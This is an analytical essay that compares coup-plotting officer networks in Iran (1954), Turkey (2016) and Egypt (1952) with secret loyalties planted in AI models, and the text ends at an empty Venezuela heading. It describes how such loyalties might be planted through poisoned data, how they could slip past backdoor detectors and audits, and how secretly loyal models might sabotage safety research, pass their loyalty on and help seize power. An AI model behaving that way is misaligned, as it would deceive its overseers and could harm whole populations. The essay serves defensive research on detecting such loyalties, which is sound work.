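# Where covert officer networks fail as analogues for secret loyalties planted in AI

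## What an officer conspiracy and a secretly loyal AI have in common

A covert officer network is a secret group of serving officers who are loyal to one another, or to an outside body, rather than to the chain of command. Such networks have prepared coups in several countries. A secret loyalty is a disposition that someone has deliberately put into an AI model so that it advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its users, operators or auditors. That actor is called the model's principal and may be a person, an organisation or a state.

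Writers on AI risk describe secretly loyal models using terms for human infiltrators, such as "spy", "sleeper agent" and "insider". The accuracy of this comparison matters in practice because armies and governments have long experience of finding hidden allegiances among people. Some of that experience should apply to secretly loyal models if they resemble disloyal officers closely enough, but defenders need other methods where the two differ.

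### Why plotters need other officers

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought explains coups using an account from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight others in their own army, and if there is a struggle they want to end up on the winning side. What each unit does therefore depends on what it expects the other units to do, so the larger side does not necessarily win. A regime that most officers dislike can stand for years because each officer correctly expects the others to arrest a mutineer.

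The plotters have to replace that expectation with the belief that the coup has already succeeded. This is why plotters have long seized radio stations and broadcast claims of support that are modest enough to believe. Another tactic in Singh's book is to call the senior commanders together, announce that everyone present has agreed, and wait for an objection that nobody dares to make. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the army prefers the old government, as long as those soldiers have no safe way to find out that they are the majority. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) likewise notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening.

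For a coup to succeed, enough units must act, and enough of the rest must stand aside, at the same moment. A senior general can sometimes order this. Officers without that authority have to find out beforehand who would join them and who would hesitate, and they cannot ask openly, so they rely on a covert network. The network recruits officers from the units that matter, tells them the date, and gives each of them some assurance that the others will act too. Each of these steps also risks exposing the network, because an officer may report the approach, a message may reach the wrong reader, or a member who loses his nerve may name the others he knows.

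### What it means for a model to be loyal

The AI models discussed here consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Developers assemble training data, mostly enormous quantities of text, and an automated process adjusts the weights until the model has picked up the patterns in the data. Developers then train the model on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples to shape how it answers and what it refuses to do, and they often continue this training after release. The finished weights are stored as a file, so a company can run as many copies of the model as it has computers for, all with the same weights.

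An insider, someone with legitimate access to the model, its training data or its training systems, could use that access to plant a loyalty. Outsiders may also be able to plant one by getting poisoned data (examples that give the model a behaviour its developer did not approve) into the developer's training material. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that security tools can flag an altered line of code in ordinary software, whereas poisoned examples become learned behaviour and may leave no obvious trace in the finished system.

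Auditors can examine the model in two ways. In a black-box audit, they give the model questions and tasks and study only its responses, much as a vetting officer interviews a candidate. In a white-box audit, they also study the model's weights and internal activity, which has no close counterpart in the vetting of soldiers.

Secret loyalties can differ a good deal from one another. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for machine-learning researchers, sort them along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. One is activation breadth. At the narrow end the model acts on its loyalty only when it meets a trigger that the attacker has defined, such as a password; at the broad end the model assesses every situation for itself. The general term for the circumstances in which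 a model acts on its loyalty is its activation condition. The other dimension is the breadth of the action space, which runs from a single action fixed in advance to whatever the model judges useful to its principal. The table shows the four corners. The example of the single fixed action under a trigger follows Banerjee and Aarne, and the other three follow Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*

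| | Narrow activation | Continuous activation |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited action** | A set phrase causes a coding model to produce insecure code | The model drops its usual refusals whenever a task would benefit the principal |
| **Free choice of action** | On detecting that it is doing safety research, the model sabotages the work and passes its loyalty to the next model | The model looks for openings all the time and takes any step that it judges unlikely to expose it |

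A spy in a ministry who is always looking for something useful is an example of continuous activation and free choice. An officer who serves correctly for years while waiting for a signal is closer to narrow activation, but he too uses his own judgement once the signal comes. Both human cases are therefore in the row where the model chooses what to do.

### Loyalties and backdoors

The remaining corner, a fixed trigger that produces a fixed action, is what computer-security researchers call a backdoor or trojan. Davidson and colleagues distinguished it from a secret loyalty, by which they meant a system that works reliably and flexibly for its true controllers, rather than one with a few abnormal behaviours selected in advance. In April 2025 they thought that an attacker might well be able to insert a trojan, but that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing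 would be very difficult at that time.

Kwon (2026) argues in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that secret loyalties weaken some established detection methods. Someone who plants a backdoor specifies a behaviour, whereas someone who plants a loyalty specifies a goal and leaves the behaviour to the model. The model must then have some representation of who the principal is and what the principal wants, and must judge in each new situation whether an action would be helpful and prudent. Neural Cleanse, one of the affected methods, searches for the smallest change to an input that will push a model into a given output. A planted trigger acts as a shortcut, so the change needed to produce the compromised output is suspiciously small. If the model relies on its own judgement instead of a trigger, there may be no shortcut to find.

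Kwon also sees advantages for the defender. A trigger could be almost anything, but only so many states, companies and powerful individuals are plausible principals, and auditors can test for them one at a time. Each test takes far more work than trying out a suspected trigger, because auditors have to see favouritism across many situations before they can tell it from noise. A goal that holds across situations probably also takes more poisoned data to instil than a simple backdoor, though how much more is unknown. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

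The line between the two has since blurred. Kwon and colleagues' definition covers any undisclosed orientation towards a principal, including one with a narrow trigger, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports on models that favour their principal only when a private activation condition holds. The experimental evidence comes from loyalties that researchers have built near the backdoor end of the range, while the coup scenarios and the comparison with a spy concern models that choose when and how to act.

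### Who draws the comparison, and what it gets right

Davidson and colleagues write that a secretly loyal system would behave "like a human spy", appearing to serve the institution while working for someone else. They use the comparison to show readers who know no machine learning why good conduct under test proves little. They discuss soldiers separately, as a contrast. They argue that mature democracies are fairly safe today because a coup requires human soldiers to cooperate and soldiers mostly will not, and that a force of loyal machines would remove that protection.

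In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee uses human sleeper agents as evidence that concealment is possible, since people can silently weigh a situation and choose the least conspicuous version of a hostile act. Banerjee also argues that a model has fewer ways to hide than a human sleeper, who can write private notes, leave packages at dead drops and talk to co-conspirators out of hearing. A developer can read a model's written reasoning and deny it any unmonitored channel, as if the sleeper wore an EEG, a recorder of brain activity, at all times. Banerjee expects monitoring to become harder as models grow more capable, so the developer's advantage may not last.

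A third use is practical. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) proposes that personnel security, the measures organisations use to guard against their trusted staff, can inform work on "AI insiders". It also criticises how little contact the two fields have had.

These comparisons all involve a single infiltrator. An officer network becomes the closer analogue once a compromised model runs in many places, as Davidson and colleagues expect it would. An entire AI workforce might be copies of one secretly loyal system, or different systems that developers adapted from it. Davidson argued in the AXRP interview that, as in a military coup, a secretly loyal tenth of the AI systems would be enough if the other nine-tenths did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

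A conspiring officer and a secretly loyal AI most resemble each other in their obedience before they act. Both do the work they are given, so a record of good service is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it seems. The harm each can do also depends on its position. A conspirator without troops is of little use to a coup, and a secretly loyal model becomes dangerous when a ministry, an army or an AI laboratory relies on it. The comparison is more speculative when it comes to patience. Banerjee expects that a secretly loyal model's best strategy would be to behave well for a long time and wait until it had real leverage, but that is a forecast about future systems. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of their day still lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme on anyone's behalf.

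### What a set of copies does not need

Three differences could spoil the analogy, and all of them come from the fact that copies share their weights.

A covert officer network grows through conversations, each with someone who might say no, whereas a secret loyalty only has to be put into a model's weights once for every copy made from them to have it. Planting the loyalty still takes some human conspirators, at least for now. Davidson supposes that the ideal coalition inside an AI company would include both the staff who give the model its final character and the staff who test it for hidden faults. That is still only a few insiders, while an officer conspiracy needs people in every unit that matters. If a chief executive could direct AI researchers to do the work, the plot might need even fewer people.

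The copies also don't have to leave a communications trail. Officers must agree on a date and tell one another, but copies of a model can favour the same principal without communicating, and the same event can activate them all if they share an activation condition. This argument is weaker for communication between the model and its principal. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* argues that a model with a flexible loyalty probably needs continuing contact, because the principal's interests change and the model has to distinguish the principal's instructions from everyone else's. Defenders could exploit this by impersonating the principal and watching what the model does.

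Finally, individual defection seems to have no counterpart among copies of an AI. A conspirator may leave the plot and inform on it because he is frightened, has a family to protect, or has changed his mind, even while his comrades remain committed. Copies with the same weights have the same disposition, so there is no obvious reason for one to break with the rest. They do not all behave identically, since each works from different inputs and some may have had further training. It is unclear whether this variation could ever lead one copy to expose the others. The insiders who planted the loyalty can still confess, just as an officer can.

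If all three differences hold, a secret loyalty would be harder to discover in the ways that expose a network of officers, such as when someone reports an approach, intercepts a message or informs on the others. It might still be detectable, though. A test that exposes one copy of the model exposes every copy with the same weights. Davidson points out that someone who has kept the weights could run a new test on them five years later, and that records of the training data may survive. Planting the loyalty can also leave traces in logs and in the history of changes to the code. It is still unclear how often officer conspiracies were discovered through recruits, messages and informers, and whether the traces a model leaves can expose a secret loyalty as well.

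## Iran, 1954: a secret officers' organisation and its records

In August and September 1954 the Iranian government arrested several hundred officers for belonging to a secret organisation of the Tudeh Party, Iran's pro-Soviet communist party. Many of them had served undetected for years. The network had grown about fivefold since 1950, so the case gives some idea of the effort and risk involved in recruiting on that scale, and how much of both someone could avoid by training a secret loyalty into an AI model instead.

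### How the network grew

The Tudeh Party was founded in 1941. According to Behrooz, in *State of paralysis (Tudeh factionalism and the 1953 coup)*, communist officers formed cells in the army a year later and worked for about two years without direct contact with the party. They made contact through Colonel Siamak of the gendarmerie, a militarised police force, who knew the party leader Abdolsamad Kambakhsh. In 1944 Kambakhsh became the officers' liaison. Abrahamian (1982), in *Iran Between Two Revolutions*, traces the two men's friendship to the early 1920s, but he regards the groups of 1944 as informal and dates the Military Organization itself to after 1949.

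The dates differ partly because the party spent the late 1940s keeping these officers at a distance. In August 1945 about twenty left-wing officers in the north-east mutinied without the party's permission. The gendarmerie routed them, and the government arrested another 43 officers. About thirty more deserted to join revolts in Azerbaijan and Kurdistan, and the government later executed twenty of them. The party wanted to stay legal, so in late 1946 it told its sympathisers in the forces to disband. Several refused, including Captain Khosrow Rouzbeh, who resigned from the party to keep the organisation going. Behrooz attributes the reunion of 1948–49 to Soviet pressure, though by then the state had already banned the party.

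The organisation recruited members through people who already knew them. The groups of 1944 met to read Marx, Engels and the Iranian writer Kasravi. Rouzbeh had taught at the Officers' College, where he impressed his students. After escaping from prison in 1950, he resumed organising secret cells among his army colleagues. A teacher or reading companion could learn a good deal about a man's opinions, and so do much of the vetting, before asking him anything dangerous.

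Abrahamian puts the membership at fewer than 100 in 1950 and more than 500 by 1954. Behrooz reports estimates from 466 to 700 and notes that the party had no clear count. The party later settled on 466, which is almost certainly too low, since military courts tried that many people in the following years and others had escaped abroad. The defendants were 22 colonels, 69 majors, 100 captains, 193 lieutenants, 19 sergeants and 63 cadets.

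### Years in place

*The Situation in Iran*, a CIA briefing paper from about the end of 1953, describes Iranian army intelligence as familiar with the officers' organisation and able to identify some of its members. In April 1953 a commission of senior officers had estimated that the armed forces as a whole contained 1,600 Tudeh members, but investigators could not work out from a total whom to arrest. In November the head of army intelligence said that his service knew of only a small proportion of the members and sympathisers in the army.

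Some of the people responsible for finding the network were probably members of it. Army intelligence had removed four of its own sixty officers, and twenty of its 25 to 30 non-commissioned officers, on suspicion of Tudeh sympathies. In November 1953, the State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in Iran to the Department of State* reported that the army was holding sixty officers but that the proof against them was "mysteriously missing" from the intelligence files. The chief of staff had lost his own list of suspects and had to ask for another. Nobody established who took the papers, but the arrests of 1954 make an inside job plausible. *Iran*, a Time magazine article from that September, reported that those arrested included the officer who cleared appointments to posts dealing with American military aid. The police security chief who screened applicants for Tudeh connections was also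 a member.

Abrahamian quotes a CIA report that the members "forestalled detection by excelling at their work". They also took few actions that could have given them away. The organisation arranged the 1950 prison escape that freed Rouzbeh and several party leaders. In 1952 and 1953 it gathered intelligence on plots against Mohammad Mossadeq, the nationalist prime minister, and through the party it warned him of the coup backed by the United States and Britain. During the first attempt, which failed on 16 August 1953, one Tudeh lieutenant acted on his own initiative and helped Mossadeq's guards arrest the colonel who had brought the shah's decree dismissing Mossadeq.

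Three days later the second coup attempt succeeded, and the network did nothing. Its leaders had told the party they were ready to act. The party had also formed cells of experienced civilians to resist a coup, using the officers' information about depots and command centres, but it dismissed the cells before the coup came. That September saboteurs disabled a number of air force planes. The CIA counted 13 aircraft, while Time's article *IRAN* reported 25. Both blamed communists, but neither tied the sabotage to the officers' organisation.

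Abrahamian attributes the inaction mainly to where the members served. None of the 466 defendants commanded a motorised division in or near Tehran. Only five of the colonels and majors came from the cavalry, and none came from the capital's tank divisions. The network had plenty of doctors, engineers, policemen and academy staff, who could pass weapons to party members but could not seize a city. Behrooz accepts that the officers could not have carried out their own coup, but argues that this does not explain why the party put up no resistance at all. He blames the factional quarrels that had paralysed its leadership. Nureddin Kianuri, one of those leaders, recalled that party members commanded a battalion and a company that could have distributed arms.

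Both explanations help account for the network's long survival, since a conspiracy that never acts leaves investigators little evidence. Abrahamian's also points to a defence that did not require identifying the network's members. The shah personally screened appointments to the crucial units, which kept the network away from the tanks. The screening still had gaps, since one member had been responsible for the shah's own safety.

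### The suitcase

The break came by chance when, by Time's account, Colonel Hashem Sepahpur of the Tehran military governor's office met an old acquaintance in the street in mid-August 1954. Ali Abbasi was a former army captain who had resigned about ten years earlier and gone to work for the Tudeh Party. Abbasi said he was on his way to the doctor. Sepahpur knew his history, noticed that his suitcase was heavy for a sick man, and detained him. The suitcase held a plan of the shah's summer palace with a timetable of the guards' movements, and other papers, most of them in three codes.

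Abbasi held out through eight days of questioning, at a time when the security forces were torturing Tudeh members for information about their contacts in the army. On 24 August he admitted that the party had an organisation among the officers. Cryptographers broke two of the codes on 30 August. On 3 September, two colonels working in shifts broke the third, a cipher based on trigonometry. This led to many well-known names in the army and the police. By mid-September the government had announced 400 arrests.

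Time was relying on a government that had only just relaxed its censorship, and its article repeats the official claim that this was a Soviet spy ring. Behrooz warns that the regime's accounts of the party were self-serving. Papers Past's *Conspiracy in Persia*, a press report sent from Tehran on 29 August, already lists 250 police and army officers as arrested. If that figure and Time's dates are both right, a large share of the arrests came before anyone had read the ciphers. Those arrests must have rested on what Abbasi and the first prisoners said, on the papers that were not in code, or on older suspicions. The decoded papers then showed investigators how far the membership extended, which no single prisoner was likely to know.

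Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Communism iii. In Persia after 1953* describes how the security forces almost completely crushed the organisation over the next few years. The courts sentenced 144 defendants to life imprisonment, and the state executed 27, including Siamak and Rouzbeh. Rouzbeh had run the network's intelligence branch and kept what was left of the network running until his capture.

### What recruitment costs a conspiracy

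Recruitment exposes a network in several ways. The recruiter has to reveal something before he knows whether an officer will join, and an officer who refuses is then a witness. If the officer agrees, somebody must check that he is not an informer, teach him the rules of secrecy and put him in touch with other members. The network must also keep track of who he is, where he serves and who his contact is. A dozen conspirators can remember all of this, but a network of five hundred needs records, couriers and codes.

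The danger from approaches alone builds up quickly. If each approach has an independent chance p of producing a report that reaches a loyal investigator, the chance that n approaches all go safely is (1 − p)^n. Growing from 100 members to 500 takes at least 400 approaches. The network would have about a 2 per cent chance of getting through 400 approaches safely if one in a hundred led to such a report, and about a 67 per cent chance if one in a thousand did.

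The Tudeh officers' network survived long enough to grow to five hundred members, so its recruiters probably kept the risk of each approach very low. Sounding out friends and students would have helped, as would having members in the offices that received reports. The network's success may not be typical, though, because historians are less likely to write about one that a refused recruit exposes in its first year, before it can grow that large.

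Dividing a network into cells limits what each member can betray, but it also creates more connections to maintain. After the coup of 1953, the Tudeh Party cut its ordinary cells from eight people to three, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Station in Iran to the Central Intelligence Agency*. A captured member of a three-person cell can name two comrades instead of seven. But five hundred people make about 167 cells of three, compared with 63 cells of eight, and somebody has to know how to reach each cell, which brings back much of the danger the cells were meant to remove.

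In Iran, these side effects of recruitment brought the network down. Accounts of its discovery don't mention anyone refusing to join. Instead, investigators found a man carrying the organisation's papers. The officers may have been able to make the army's files disappear, but their organisation had so many members that it needed records of its own.

### When training replaces recruitment

Someone who trains a secret loyalty into a model's weights avoids most of this. They don't have to approach each copy, check its sincerity or record its name, so there is no membership list to find.

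The copies also reach useful positions differently. The Tudeh network had to take its members wherever their careers had put them, so it had many doctors and cadets but no tank commanders. Customers place a model themselves and give it more responsibility as it proves useful. A ministry could still keep any single model out of its most sensitive posts without knowing whether that model is disloyal, just as the shah protected his tank divisions without knowing who the communists were.

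Planting the loyalty once may not be enough. If a government uses models from three developers, a plotter who has reached only one developer has compromised only some of those models. Developers also replace their models often, so the loyalty must survive further training or the plotters must plant it again in the successor. Each new planting exposes the plotters again, much as recruiting a new class of cadets exposed the Tudeh officers, but this happens on a handful of occasions rather than hundreds.

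The insiders are still exposed as the officers were, because they have to find one another and any of them may inform. Needing only a few people helps them greatly. If a plot needs three, one has to approach the other two. Even if each approach carried a 20 per cent risk of a report, far more than a network of hundreds could withstand, the plot would have a 64 per cent chance of surviving both. But the plotters lose the freedom to choose whom to ask. A Tudeh recruiter who had doubts about one lieutenant could try another, since almost any officer was of some use. Davidson's ideal coalition inside an AI company consists of particular people in particular jobs, whom the plotters may not have known long enough to rely on. An insider without the right colleagues has to get access some other way, and the company can restrict and record that access.

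Training also leaves evidence in the poisoned examples, which a developer can screen for, and in the logs of whoever added them. For a simple backdoor, 250 documents were enough. If a loyalty takes more, the evidence might be several hundred or a few thousand documents scattered through an enormous body of training data. Training has an advantage for the plotter, because a failed attempt creates no new witness. The plotter can delete a model that fails to acquire the loyalty, whereas an officer who turns down a conspiracy remembers the conversation. Logs of the attempt may remain, however.

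The plotters may also be able to delete the poisoned examples afterwards, but they have to keep the weights, because the loyalty exists nowhere else. The Tudeh officers could have burned Abbasi's papers and still had a network, though a badly organised one. The surviving weights are hard for a defender to interpret, however. Sepahpur's colleagues could see that they were holding coded documents, and they had a prisoner to question about them. A file of weights is an unreadable mass of numbers whether or not it contains a secret loyalty, so finding one gives an investigator no reason for suspicion.

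## Turkey, 2016: messages and calls as evidence of membership

Investigators who obtain a conspiracy's messages can find its members without capturing any of them or persuading anyone to talk. Turkish intelligence tried this in early 2016, when it obtained the records of an encrypted messaging service that it believed belonged to followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen. Prosecutors based thousands of cases on the records. In *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkish courts had concluded far too much from them.

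### Two accounts of the coup attempt

On the night of 15 July 2016, members of the Turkish armed forces who called themselves the Peace at Home Council tried to overthrow the government. More than 8,000 military personnel took part. They bombed parliament and the presidential compound, took the chief of the general staff hostage and fired on people who came out to oppose them. The government counted more than 250 dead.

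The next day the authorities blamed Gülen, who lived in Pennsylvania. On 20 July the National Security Council, which advises the government, stated that his followers in the armed forces had instigated the coup. Prosecutors said his movement had spent decades educating able students and placing them in public institutions. They said it organised members there into cells of up to five people, each under a "brother" and unaware of the other cells, and that supervisors known as imams were responsible for a region, a trade or an institution.

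Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR faults Turkey in 947 more cases over post-coup terrorism convictions* notes that the movement denies any part in the coup attempt or in terrorism. The Center, which is critical of the Turkish government, dates the state's campaign against the movement to December 2013. Corruption investigations that month implicated President Erdoğan and members of his family, and he dismissed the investigations as a Gülenist conspiracy. Gülen had earlier been prosecuted for leading a terrorist organisation, but his acquittal became final in 2008. The European court did not have to decide who organised the coup attempt, and its judgment presents the state's version as an accusation.

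### From a server in Lithuania to a list of names

The messaging service, ByLock, appeared in Google's app store in early 2014 and offered encrypted messages, calls and email. Users could register without giving a name, telephone number or email address. They could contact one another only after exchanging usernames or codes. The intelligence agency (MİT) took this as a sign that the developers had designed ByLock for a network of cells.

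MİT gained access to ByLock's main server, in Lithuania, in early 2016. It found 215,092 registered users and recovered about 17 million messages, and it judged that about 15 million of these concerned the movement's affairs. Dividing members into cells did not protect them from this, because the server held records on everyone who used ByLock.

The records contained usernames, which investigators still had to link to people. They identified nine internet addresses that the server used and searched Turkish internet providers' logs for connections to those addresses. They then matched the address at the Turkish end of each connection to a telephone or broadband subscriber. The logs were incomplete because ByLock's administrator blocked some Turkish addresses in November 2014. Users in Turkey then had to connect through a virtual private network, which hides the user's own address. Investigators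 could identify these users from the logs only if they had connected earlier or while the private network was off.

By March 2017 MİT had a list of 129,862 ByLock users. That December the authorities removed 11,480 people, equal to about 9 per cent of the March list. The logs had correctly recorded their connections to the ByLock server, but another application, Mor Beyin ("Purple Brain"), had directed them there without their knowledge. Defendants also questioned the evidence because several subscribers can share one internet address at the same time.

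Telephone records were supporting evidence. According to prosecutors, members used mobile lines registered in other people's names and replaced the line and handset about every three months. In Yalçınkaya's case, an appeal court used telephone records along with the internet logs to check whether he had used ByLock. In later cases, the government argued that call records, bank activity, union membership and social media posts also supported the convictions. *AİHM’den 947 başvurucu için ihlâl kararı* (Kara, 2026) reports that this argument did not change the European court's view.

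### What the records could not show about the coup

From May 2016, MİT shared ByLock data, including the addresses of people who had connected, with the police and other bodies, but the coup attempt still went ahead in July. ByLock had gone offline early in the year, so its messages could not have contained the plotters' final arrangements. The authorities could use the messages to identify people with some connection to the movement, but still had to work out which of them, if any, were preparing to use force.

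The records may also have been least useful for finding the people who mattered most to a coup. According to the prosecutors, the imams responsible for the army, the police, the judiciary and MİT were more careful about how they communicated than other members. A 2020 police report counted 5,922 ByLock users among 8,723 people charged as members of a secret structure in law enforcement. If all those charges were correct, about a third of these members did not appear as users. The true share of members who avoided ByLock could be higher, because some of the charges were probably based on the ByLock list.

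The prosecutions reached far beyond the armed forces. The justice minister's figures for July 2026, reported by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, show that more than 720,000 people had been investigated over alleged links to the movement and more than 127,000 had been convicted, about sixteen times the number of military personnel who took part in the coup attempt. The government also dismissed some 130,000 civil servants by emergency decree. The Center's *European rights court faults Turkey for unfair trials of 591 people convicted* reports that 10,485 people were still in prison and proceedings continued against another 83,404. Not all of these cases depended on ByLock.

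### The Yalçınkaya judgment

Yüksel Yalçınkaya taught at a state school in Kayseri, in central Turkey. Police arrested him in September 2016 after identifying him as a ByLock user, which he denied. A court sentenced him to six years and three months in prison for membership of an armed terrorist organisation. His alleged use of ByLock was the decisive evidence. The court also noted his account at Bank Asya, which the authorities associated with the movement, and his membership of a trade union and a teachers' association, both legal at the time.

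In 2020, after his domestic appeals had failed, a police report described what he had supposedly done on ByLock. The account had six contacts. It had sent one message, a greeting that gave his name, and received one, "Hello teacher", eight months later. It had also received forwarded emails, some praising the movement or encouraging people to collect money for it.

Membership of an armed terrorist organisation is a crime of specific intent in Turkish law, so the defendant must know that the organisation commits crimes or aims to, must want it to succeed, and must willingly act within its hierarchy. Turkey's Court of Cassation had described the movement as having seven layers, and accepted that people in the first two might not know the aims that made it criminal. Yet Turkish courts treated using ByLock as sufficient proof of membership, regardless of what the messages contained or who received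 them.

The European Court of Human Rights held by eleven votes to six that this violated Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits punishment without law. The judges accepted that ByLock was not an ordinary commercial application and that using it could suggest some connection with the movement. They did not decide whether Yalçınkaya had used it. They objected that the Turkish courts had created an "almost automatic presumption of guilt" by inferring guilt from use of ByLock without establishing what Yalçınkaya himself knew or intended.

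The court also found, by sixteen votes to one, that the trial had been unfair. Yalçınkaya could not examine the raw ByLock data, and the Turkish courts had neither explained why nor properly tested the data's reliability themselves. The judges found unanimously that using his union and association memberships to support the conviction violated his freedom of association.

### What has followed

The court called the problem systemic and noted that more than 8,000 similar applications were waiting. It found violations for 239 applicants in July 2025, 2,420 in December 2025, 893 in June 2026 and 947 in September 2026, about 4,500 in all. In May 2026 its Grand Chamber ruled in favour of Şaban Yasak because the Turkish courts had not established that he knew of the movement's alleged criminal aims. Justice Uphold's *Yasak / Turkey Judgment* describes the ruling as an expanded application of the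 earlier reasoning, in which the judges accepted that evidence existed but asked whether it proved the mental element of the crime.

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers supervises how states carry out the court's judgments. In *H46-41 Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2025), the Committee welcomed examples of Turkish courts, particularly the Court of Cassation, examining knowledge and intent properly, and asked for more examples from trial courts. Only 24 of 1,499 reopened cases had ended in final acquittals by December 2026, according to government figures in Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in post-coup convictions* (2026). Turkish officials reject the court's criticism and say the prosecutions were necessary to dismantle a clandestine organisation inside the state.

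A log entry shows that a device contacted a server. To conclude that its owner belonged to a conspiracy, investigators must also establish that he used the service deliberately, that he used it to deal with the conspirators, and that he knew and shared their purpose. The people Mor Beyin had redirected had not used ByLock deliberately. In Yalçınkaya's case, the Turkish courts never established that he knew and shared the conspirators' purpose. Investigators can still use traces of contact to decide where to look, as even the European court accepted for ByLock.

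### Whom a loyal model needs to hear from

Copies of a secretly loyal model would not need an encrypted messaging app like ByLock, since they share a loyalty from the start. An investigator could read every message between them and find nothing about the plot.

An April 2026 essay on secret loyalties argues that a secretly loyal model may still need messages from its principal, because the principal's wishes can change. A model that serves a minister, for instance, may need updates on whether he still supports the prime minister or now wants the job himself. It must also be able to identify which instructions are his.

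It might do this with a password, by checking whether the person knows something only the principal should know, by recognising the principal's writing style, or by some combination of these. Officers face the same problem when a stranger claims to bring orders from their leader, but they can often settle it by asking a comrade or meeting the leader in person. A model usually has only the text or other data in front of it.

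Investigators would learn very little from a record of who had contacted the model. ByLock accounts were informative because hardly anyone outside the movement seems to have known of the service before the coup. Millions of people use a popular AI model, so investigators would have no reason to suspect a politician or a chief executive just for having written to it. They would have to look for conversations in which the model treats one person differently from others. If the principal rarely contacts the model, those conversations will be hard to find among the rest.

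### Impersonating the principal

Auditors can stage such a conversation themselves by posing as the principal, rather than waiting for a real one. This is why the essay describes the model's need to recognise him as a weakness. The simplest test is to make the same harmful request under many names and compare how often the model complies with each. If it refuses almost everyone but regularly helps one person, the auditors have reason to investigate.

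A developer can do more than an outside auditor, who may be able to send the model only text. The essay suggests editing the model's written reasoning, training it on invented documents until it believes it is dealing with its principal, or altering its beliefs more directly. Each method is meant to make the deception convincing enough for the model to act on its loyalty.

Counter-intelligence services use a similar method on people when an officer poses as a foreign handler to approach a suspected spy. They may get only one good attempt, since a spy who sees through it will be more careful afterwards and may warn others. Auditors can restart a model from the same state and try a different story. The new run has no memory of the failed attempt unless somebody supplies one, so auditors can fail thousands of times and still try again.

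The test works best if the loyalty affects how the model follows instructions. The essay calls this "differential corrigibility", meaning that the model works harder or ignores its usual limits when a request appears to come from the principal. Impersonating the principal would reveal nothing if the model promoted his interests without giving him special treatment as a user, for example by slanting its advice to a ministry in his favour while refusing the same harmful requests from him as from anybody else.

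Such a model might not need contact either. The essay claims only that continuing communication is probably necessary, and the claim is weakest for a model that acts on its own judgement. If the principal is a public figure, the model can learn much of what he wants from the news and documents it reads in its ordinary work. Some goals, such as keeping a particular person in office, also need little updating. Whoever plants the loyalty again in a successor model could revise its instructions at the same time.

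The essay concedes that a sophisticated installer would prepare for this test by training the model not to respond to a message that merely claims to come from the principal. Auditors would then need to test the model in realistic situations, and if it expects a password, they would have to discover it. However, a strict check also makes the model ignore the principal whenever he cannot prove who he is, and any proof he gives may remain in the logs of the company that runs the model. An installer who relaxes the check to make the model more useful also makes the principal easier to impersonate.

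These problems make a negative result hard to interpret. The model may have no loyalty, or the auditors may have impersonated the wrong person, or the right person unconvincingly. Positive results can also be wrong. If auditors test 200 possible principals and each test has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, they should expect about two false alarms from a model with no loyalty to anyone. They can remove most of these by repeating the test with new scenarios, which takes much less effort than reopening a criminal trial.

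Repeating a test does not explain why a real difference exists. The essay suggests that a model might become loyal to its creators by accident, partly because such loyalty is common among the people and fictional characters in its training data. An auditor could therefore find that a model consistently obeys its developer's chief executive more readily than anyone else, even though he never asked for this and does not know about it. Accusing him on that basis would repeat the Turkish courts' mistake. The auditor would first have to search the training data and development records for evidence that someone had planted the loyalty.

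## Egypt, 1952, and Venezuela, 1992: officers who informed

Auditors may impersonate a principal to get a model to reveal a secret loyalty, but human conspiracies are often exposed without such prompting because a member talks. The Free Officers in Egypt and the Revolutionary Bolivarian Movement-200 (MBR-200) in Venezuela each stayed hidden for years before the secret leaked shortly before they acted. Neither government made much use of the warning. The two cases give some idea of how much protection informers provide, and so of how much defenders lose if the copies of a secretly loyal model never inform on one another.

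### Egypt: the plotters hear about the leak

The Free Officers were a nationalist group in the Egyptian army led by Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser. Abdel Malek, in *The Crisis in Nasser's Egypt*, dates the secret organisation from 1948, but in other accounts, five officers formed its first cell in 1949. A CIA report on the 1952 coup traces the army's anger to 1948, when censors failed to hide an arms scandal that reportedly involved the commander-in-chief and the chief of staff.

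Some members already belonged to other secret groups. Youssef Seddik, who joined in 1951, came from a communist organisation. Recruits like him knew how to keep a secret, but informers in their other groups might hear about the new one.

By 1952 the group had become partly visible. According to EBSCO, it backed Major General Muhammad Naguib in elections to the Officers' Club in Cairo because it wanted a respected senior officer on its side. That summer King Farouk interfered when the prime minister tried to replace the minister of defence, and the officers began to fear that their plans would be discovered and they would be arrested. They ordered the coup for 23 July.

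The Friday Times' *After the Coup 1952* attributes the timing to a leak from the cabinet. The officers had planned to act on 2–3 August, but on 19 July Naguib learned that the king had a list of dissident officers and was about to arrest them, so the plotters moved on the night of 22 July. EBSCO's account supports the fear of arrest but does not mention a list, so the list is less certain.

If there was a list, the palace, unlike Iranian army intelligence, had the names of the officers plotting against it and about three days to use them. By the CIA's account, the cabinet that fell in the coup was only two days old, so the king was changing governments at a time when he could have been arresting the plotters. During the coup, the plotters arrested the commander-in-chief and the chief of staff.

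An informer gives a government an advantage only until the conspirators find out. A developer that discovers a secret loyalty could probably hide the discovery from the model, since the running copies know only what is in their training and what people show them. It would be harder to hide the discovery from the insiders who planted the loyalty, because they work in the same company and may hear of the investigation, as Naguib heard of the arrests.

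### Venezuela: a warning that arrived as a rumour

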